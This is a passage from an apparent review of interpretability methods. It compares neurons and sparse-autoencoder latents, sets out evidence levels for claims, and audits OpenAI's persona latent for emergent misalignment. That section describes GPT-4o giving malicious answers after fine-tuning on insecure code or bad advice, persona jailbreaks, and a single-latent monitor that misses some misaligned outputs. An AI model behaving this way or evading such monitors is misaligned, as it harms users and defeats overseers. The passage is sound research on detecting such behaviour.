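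*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire that appeared in November, tested the case more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which partly justifies Cammarata's focus on strong activity. But the remaining 7.8% is still a lot to interpret. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, it would be about 1,100 neurons per token, compared with tens or hundreds of active latents in a typical dictionary.

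They also had AI research agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. As with latents, this test samples few texts that fit the description but do not activate the neuron. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could undo. This harder test closely resembles the stricter test that Bricken and colleagues proposed for latents in 2023.

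The results answer some of the objections. A description that can substitute for a neuron's strong activity is more than a pattern someone noticed afterwards. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also classify neurons mainly by what they compute, and only secondarily by whether the texts that activate them have related meanings, so they are partly answering a different question.

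*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable neurons seem depends on the prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate new behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail. The BERT study found such failures when it changed datasets, though for entries of the residual stream rather than neurons.

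*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both of these unrelated contexts, it makes the token "John" more likely. The neuron's automated description, which is based on when it fires, leaves out the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

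This is evidence that many neurons have a simple effect even when their inputs look mixed. Some labels are still unreliable, though, since someone who used the "John" neuron to detect Bible passages would also detect discussions of password cracking.

### Neuron communities

Arora and colleagues began with tasks they had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together, without choosing the tasks in advance. They ran ten million prompts and estimated each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction at the last token:

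influence = |activity × slope of the log-probability|

For each prompt, they recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used a clustering algorithm to find tightly linked groups, which they call communities. They set aside 17 neurons that were among the most influential on over 20% of prompts.

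A community has to pass three tests on a new prompt. Each test ablates MLP neurons in a chosen set of layers while the rest of the network, including attention, runs normally. First, ablating the community must change the prediction substantially. Second, ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-active ones must also change it substantially. Third, ablating all of them except the community and the always-active ones must leave the prediction nearly the same.

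One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it becomes "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating the community changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the community's six neurons and four always-active ones, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053.

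Ablating any one of the six neurons had little effect because the others could compensate, so testing neurons only one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. Some communities lack such backups. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, including ones for closing brackets, plural endings, addition and multiplication. A community of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when they required at least four layers and to 3.3% when they required at least twelve. Randomly shuffled communities reached about 3% for at least one layer, because each prompt offers many combinations of communities and layers, and some will pass at random. Chance may therefore account for a good part of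 the 10.3%.

Even for the prompts counted as explained, the explanation covers only the chosen layers. Most of the communities also perform fairly simple functions. Of those that a language model classified, 42% complete common phrases and 20% suppress particular words, while under 4% retrieve information or compute something.

The low coverage does not show that the other 90% of prompts need something other than neurons. The method examines only the last token, so it misses computations that begin at earlier positions. It also assigns each neuron to one group per clustering run, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours. Finally, it finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

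### What neurons save and what they miss

Researchers can study neurons without training a dictionary, and they can examine the same neurons at every stage of a model's training. They don't have to choose a random seed or dictionary width, and a circuit made of neurons does not include an unexplained reconstruction error. A description of neurons can also be incomplete, for instance because it ignores weak activity, but researchers then know exactly which neurons they left out.

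Some of these advantages disappear when a concept involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Researchers then have to group the neurons, and these groups are learned units with problems similar to those of latents. For example, the communities that Shilov and colleagues found depend on the prompts and on how finely the algorithm divides the network. Such groups need repeated runs and random controls, as dictionaries do.

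Neurons also cover only the MLP layers, not attention or the residual stream. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and similar studies read concepts from the residual stream, where neurons cannot replace probes or dictionaries. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects other methods to work better for the residual stream and attention.

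Interpretable neurons would not disprove superposition either. The 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output directions would have to overlap unless nearly all of them duplicated others, so the features could still be in superposition in the residual stream. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also treats superposition and polysemanticity as separate concepts.

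### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would study neurons and latents in the same model, on the same text and at matching sites. For MLP neurons, the best match is either an SAE trained on the neurons' activations or a transcoder, which, like the neurons, turns the layer's input into its output. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on neuron activations, but only in their one-layer model. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and latents in Llama 3.1 8B, but their SAEs for the MLP layers reconstruct the layer's output rather than the neurons' activations.

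Raters should judge neurons and latents by the same rule, without knowing which is which. The rule should state in advance when two meanings count as related. Raters should see examples from the whole range of activity and be told what share of the unit's natural activity falls in each interval. They should also judge random directions, to show how often they find a meaning where none is expected. The 2023 rater study was blinded and covered the whole range, but it relied on one rater and a tiny model. Cammarata's 90% is an estimate for neurons alone, so comparing it with dictionaries would require rating latents by the same rule.

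A fair comparison also requires equal effort in describing neurons and latents. Tigges and colleagues described neurons using agents that could run experiments, and reached a detection score of 95%. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues only showed examples to a language model, and its median detection score for latents was 74%. The scores may differ because of the method or the model rather than any difference between neurons and latents.

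Raters should judge equal numbers of randomly chosen latents and neurons. If 90% of latents and 85% of neurons have a single meaning, detecting the difference reliably takes about 700 of each. When researchers select units for a task, the sets they choose from should also be similar in size, because a larger set is more likely to contain a unit that fits the task by chance. Arora and colleagues roughly met this condition, with 32,768 Llama Scope latents and 28,672 neuron poles per layer. The one-layer study did not, because it had eight times as many latents as neurons.

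The causal tests should use the same prompts, the same kind of ablation and a method of estimating effects that works well for both neurons and latents. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, and Li and Subramani ran the same tests on neurons and latents across six tasks. Their results on circuit size conflict, so the tests are worth repeating on one model with both ways of estimating effects. Researchers should also report how much of each latent circuit's effect passes through the reconstruction error. Otherwise, a small latent circuit might match a neuron circuit only because the error node carries part of the effect.

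## Matching a claim to its evidence

Researchers need different amounts of evidence for different claims, whether they are studying a latent, a neuron or a probe's direction. The claim that a latent fires on insults can be true even if the model doesn't use that latent to determine its answer.

### Five levels of claim

The table lists five claims about a latent and a property X, from weakest to strongest.

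| Level | Claim | Least evidence needed | Control that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It fires on X | Examples from its whole range of activity, plus examples of X collected without looking at the latent | Text that resembles X but lacks it, and text from another source |
| 2 | Its activity carries information about X | It predicts X on new data better than chance, after a correction for the number of latents searched | Shuffled labels or knockoffs, and a baseline such as word counts |
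| 3 | Changing it changes the output | Ablation or steering shifts the output as the label predicts, while the text stays coherent | The same change to random latents |
| 4 | The model uses it in this behaviour | It is active during the behaviour, and removing only that activity weakens the behaviour on new prompts | The same removal for random latents, and on unrelated tasks |
| 5 | It is a basic unit of the model | It returns across seeds and widths, and splitting or merging it makes the explanation worse | Different units that explain the behaviour equally well |

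A latent can meet one of the first two levels without meeting the other. In Enkhbayar's sentiment study, the latent with the highest score was active on 74% of the film-review sentences, so it was not specific to positive reviews, but its strength helped to predict which reviews were positive. Enkhbayar reports an accuracy of 77.4% only for the sentences he trained the classifier on, so it is unknown how well such latents predict sentiment in new sentences.

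Controls at the first level matter because two labels can fit the same data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a unit that fires on doctors looks the same as one that fires on men. Only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Distinguishing them requires sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

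Steering alone cannot raise a claim from level 3 to level 4, because the model may never use the steered direction without intervention. Researchers have no accepted test for level 5, since even latents that appear with every random seed may reflect the training method.

### Claims and methods in 50 papers

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often interpretability papers make claims that sound stronger than their evidence. They used Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, an associational question is whether certain activations predict refusal. An interventional question is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question is whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it failed to refuse.

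Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers, extracted 186 claims and rated each claim's method and wording on a three-rung scale. For methods, probing or recording when a latent fires counted as rung 1, ablation and steering as rung 2, and tests of whether a component is necessary or unique as rung 3. For wording, "correlates with" counted as rung 1, "mediates" as rung 2, and "encodes", "represents", "controls" and "the circuit" as rung 3. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method, so a probing result reported as "the model encodes X" had a gap of two rungs.

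Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 53.5% had a gap, including 12.4% with a gap of two. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. On average, 64% of the claims in papers on circuit discovery had a gap, compared with 35% in applied papers.

These figures depend heavily on the coder. When seven language models rated the same claims with identical instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in only 42% of claims in this rerun. Agreement on the wording was 0.56 (1 is perfect), below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers, and 84% of those needed no correction.

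The coding rules were also strict. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the paper later said otherwise. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that came only from such conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. They present the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

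They also offer a checklist, on which researchers write down:

1. the exact quantity they measured
2. the rung of their method
3. the rung of their claim
4. whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's (if it isn't, they should add experiments or weaken the wording)
5. which alternative explanations they have not ruled out
6. what they varied to test robustness, such as prompts, seeds or the type of ablation
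7. where the result applies, for example one model and one grammatical task.

The checklist is useful, but it conflicts with the review's own coding. It lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, whereas the coders placed "encodes" on the highest rung. A probing paper that used the word would therefore pass the checklist and still have a gap of two rungs in the review. Since even a paper on wording treats "encodes" inconsistently, other researchers should avoid or define the word.

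The ladder, whose levels 1 and 2 in the table are associational and level 3 interventional, also doesn't cover claims about basic units. Those claims need evidence that rules out other decompositions. Joshi and colleagues call this requirement identifiability, and a low SAE loss doesn't meet it.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanisms across runs and under small changes, and predictive if it can anticipate how a model will behave in new conditions. Their verdicts on SAEs and probes were:

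| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

This is a position paper, and its verdicts are judgements rather than measurements. Its case against SAEs is that steering with a latent works on only some inputs and often affects several behaviours at once, and that latents depend on the training data. In one cited example, a latent for refusal found in chat data did not carry over to web text.

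With both methods, whether a claim is falsifiable depends on the claim. Bricken and colleagues tested whether a latent fires on Arabic script, which is easy to check. But the claim that a latent "is related to deception" is so vague that almost any result would fit it.

The verdicts on reproducibility are less fair. SAEs get a "no", which is right for claims about basic units, but "partly" would be fairer overall. Other researchers can check a claim about a published latent exactly, because running the same dictionary on the same text gives the same activations. Many latents also reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, at least in GPT-2.

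By Lee and colleagues' standard, probing should also be rated "partly" rather than "yes". Logistic regression with a suitable penalty has a single best solution, so repeated runs on the same data give the same probe. But the standard also requires a finding to hold when the data changes, and Joshi and colleagues point out that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions for the same concept.

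On prediction, "maybe" fits the mixed record of both methods on unfamiliar data.

### An audit of the persona latents

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it combines several kinds of evidence. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues claim that one "toxic persona" latent controls this effect more strongly than any other and can predict which models will show it.

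In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance. They then measured how often each model gave malicious or unethical answers to 44 prompts. They trained a dictionary, a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

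The researchers ranked the latents by the increase in their average activity on the 44 prompts, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original model with each of these, then tested the 40 that caused the most misalignment at a range of strengths, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. This left ten latents. The strongest was tenth in the original ranking, so they call it latent #10.

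In web text, latent #10 fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity separated these from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second figure is better evidence because both kinds of jailbreak came from the same collection, while the harmless prompts came from a different dataset and may also have differed in length or style.

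The latent therefore carries information about persona jailbreaks, which is level 2. The label "toxic persona" is broader and relies more on the strongest examples. One of these is a news report about awards for sexist remarks, which is about toxic speech but less clearly about a persona. Testing the label properly would require examples from the latent's whole range of activity, including ordinary text.

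In steering experiments, adding the latent's direction to the original model's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting the direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This is strong evidence for level 3. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a follow-up by two of the researchers, also shows the typical effects of random latents for comparison, although it used a new selection of latents.

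**Whether the model uses the latent**

The increase in latent #10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is partly circular because the researchers had chosen the latent for its increase in nine of those models. Models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose it. Steering towards the latent also lowered the original model's loss on the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones, so training on bad advice would tend to strengthen the latent.

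The latent's activity gave early warning of misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to provide this kind of prediction.

The main gap at level 4 is that subtracting a direction differs from removing the latent's own activity. Suppose fine-tuning raises the latent's activity from 1 to 3. Subtracting 2 units would undo the increase, and if misalignment then fell, the increase was probably helping to cause it. But steering might subtract 20 units on every token, whether or not the latent was active there, and the model could become better behaved because the subtraction was so large. A stricter test would return latent #10 to its original activity in the misaligned models, and do the same for random latents whose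 activity had risen by a similar amount.

A monitor that tracked only latent #10 would miss some answers graded as misaligned. After fine-tuning on some datasets written by people, GPT-4o gave such answers although latent #10 was not very active. Many of that model's answers were incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect.

The evidence doesn't reach level 5, the claim that latent #10 is a basic unit. Latent #10 increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire does increase factual errors. No single latent reproduces the mix of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

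OpenAI later found other latents with strong effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that ranking latents by their increase in activity may miss the ones that matter most. They instead estimated each latent's effect on the probability of misaligned answers. A "provocative" latent ranked first, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53%, more than any other latent they tested. They used different models from the first study, so the result can't be compared directly with that for latent #10, but it shows that "most strongly" depends on which latents researchers test. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a latent for the helpful assistant best restored good behaviour. Its activity had fallen the most, and steering with it brought misalignment below 1%.

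A dictionary may not be necessary to find such a direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The resulting vector also caused misalignment in an aligned model, and ablating it from several misaligned models made them more aligned.

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot test latent #10, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought the rates in misaligned models close to their original levels. These results suggest that such latents play a general role, and make it less likely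 that the OpenAI result was an artifact of one dictionary.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona subspace before training any misaligned model. This helps to distinguish a cause that was already present from a description fitted afterwards. It also compares the subspace with random ones of the same rank, a control it calls mandatory. If the cause is a subspace, several sets of directions could describe it, which is another reason not to treat latent #10 as a basic unit.

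The OpenAI study firmly establishes level 3 and provides substantial but incomplete evidence for level 4. A claim that matches the evidence is that steering along latent #10 raises or lowers misalignment in the GPT-4o models tested, and that the latent became more active in those misaligned by fine-tuning on bad synthetic data. The word "control" in the paper's title is slightly stronger than this, and would have counted as a gap of one in the review. OpenAI told a wider audience that it had found "a misaligned persona feature" in GPT-4o's activations, which readers could easily take as a claim about the model's own units.

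### When usefulness is enough

Some researchers think that success on a task is sufficient validation. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to a real goal, then judge a method by its results on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as reconstruction error or description scores. This avoids the problem that random controls can do well on some internal measures.

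Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. A method may succeed for a reason that no longer applies when conditions change, as when probes on latents fail on unfamiliar data. Knowing what the method has found would help predict such failures. But their alternative, proving that a method recovers the right variables, has a similar weakness because the proofs depend on assumptions about the data. Researchers would have to check those assumptions in a language model too, and even a uniquely recovered latent might play no part in the model's computation.

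The amount of validation needed also depends on the task. Suppose a model represents speech with strength s and music with strength m, but a dictionary learns the mixtures p = s + m and q = s − m. A linear probe can still recover speech exactly, as (p + q)/2, so the mixing doesn't hurt classification. But an edit that raises p by 2 while holding q fixed raises both speech and music by 1. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification requires the least exact recovery of the model's variables, steering requires the right group of directions, and editing knowledge requires each variable separately. They have not yet tested how much each task requires in practice.

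Usefulness is enough when researchers can check the result directly. If a latent suggests that a dataset contains mislabelled sentences, someone can read the sentences, and it doesn't matter whether the latent is a basic unit. Usefulness is also enough for a classifier or steering method if researchers have tested it on data like the data it will be used on, they keep checking it, and it beats simpler methods. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. They don't measure the time saved, but their experience is a good reason to use an SAE to look for hypotheses.

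A developer could reasonably use latent #10 to decide which fine-tuning datasets people should inspect first. Low activity in this latent does not prove that a model is safe, since the models trained on human-written data gave bad answers even when its activity was low. The latent is also not enough to explain why a model behaves as it does, or to rule out a behaviour in conditions that nobody has tested.
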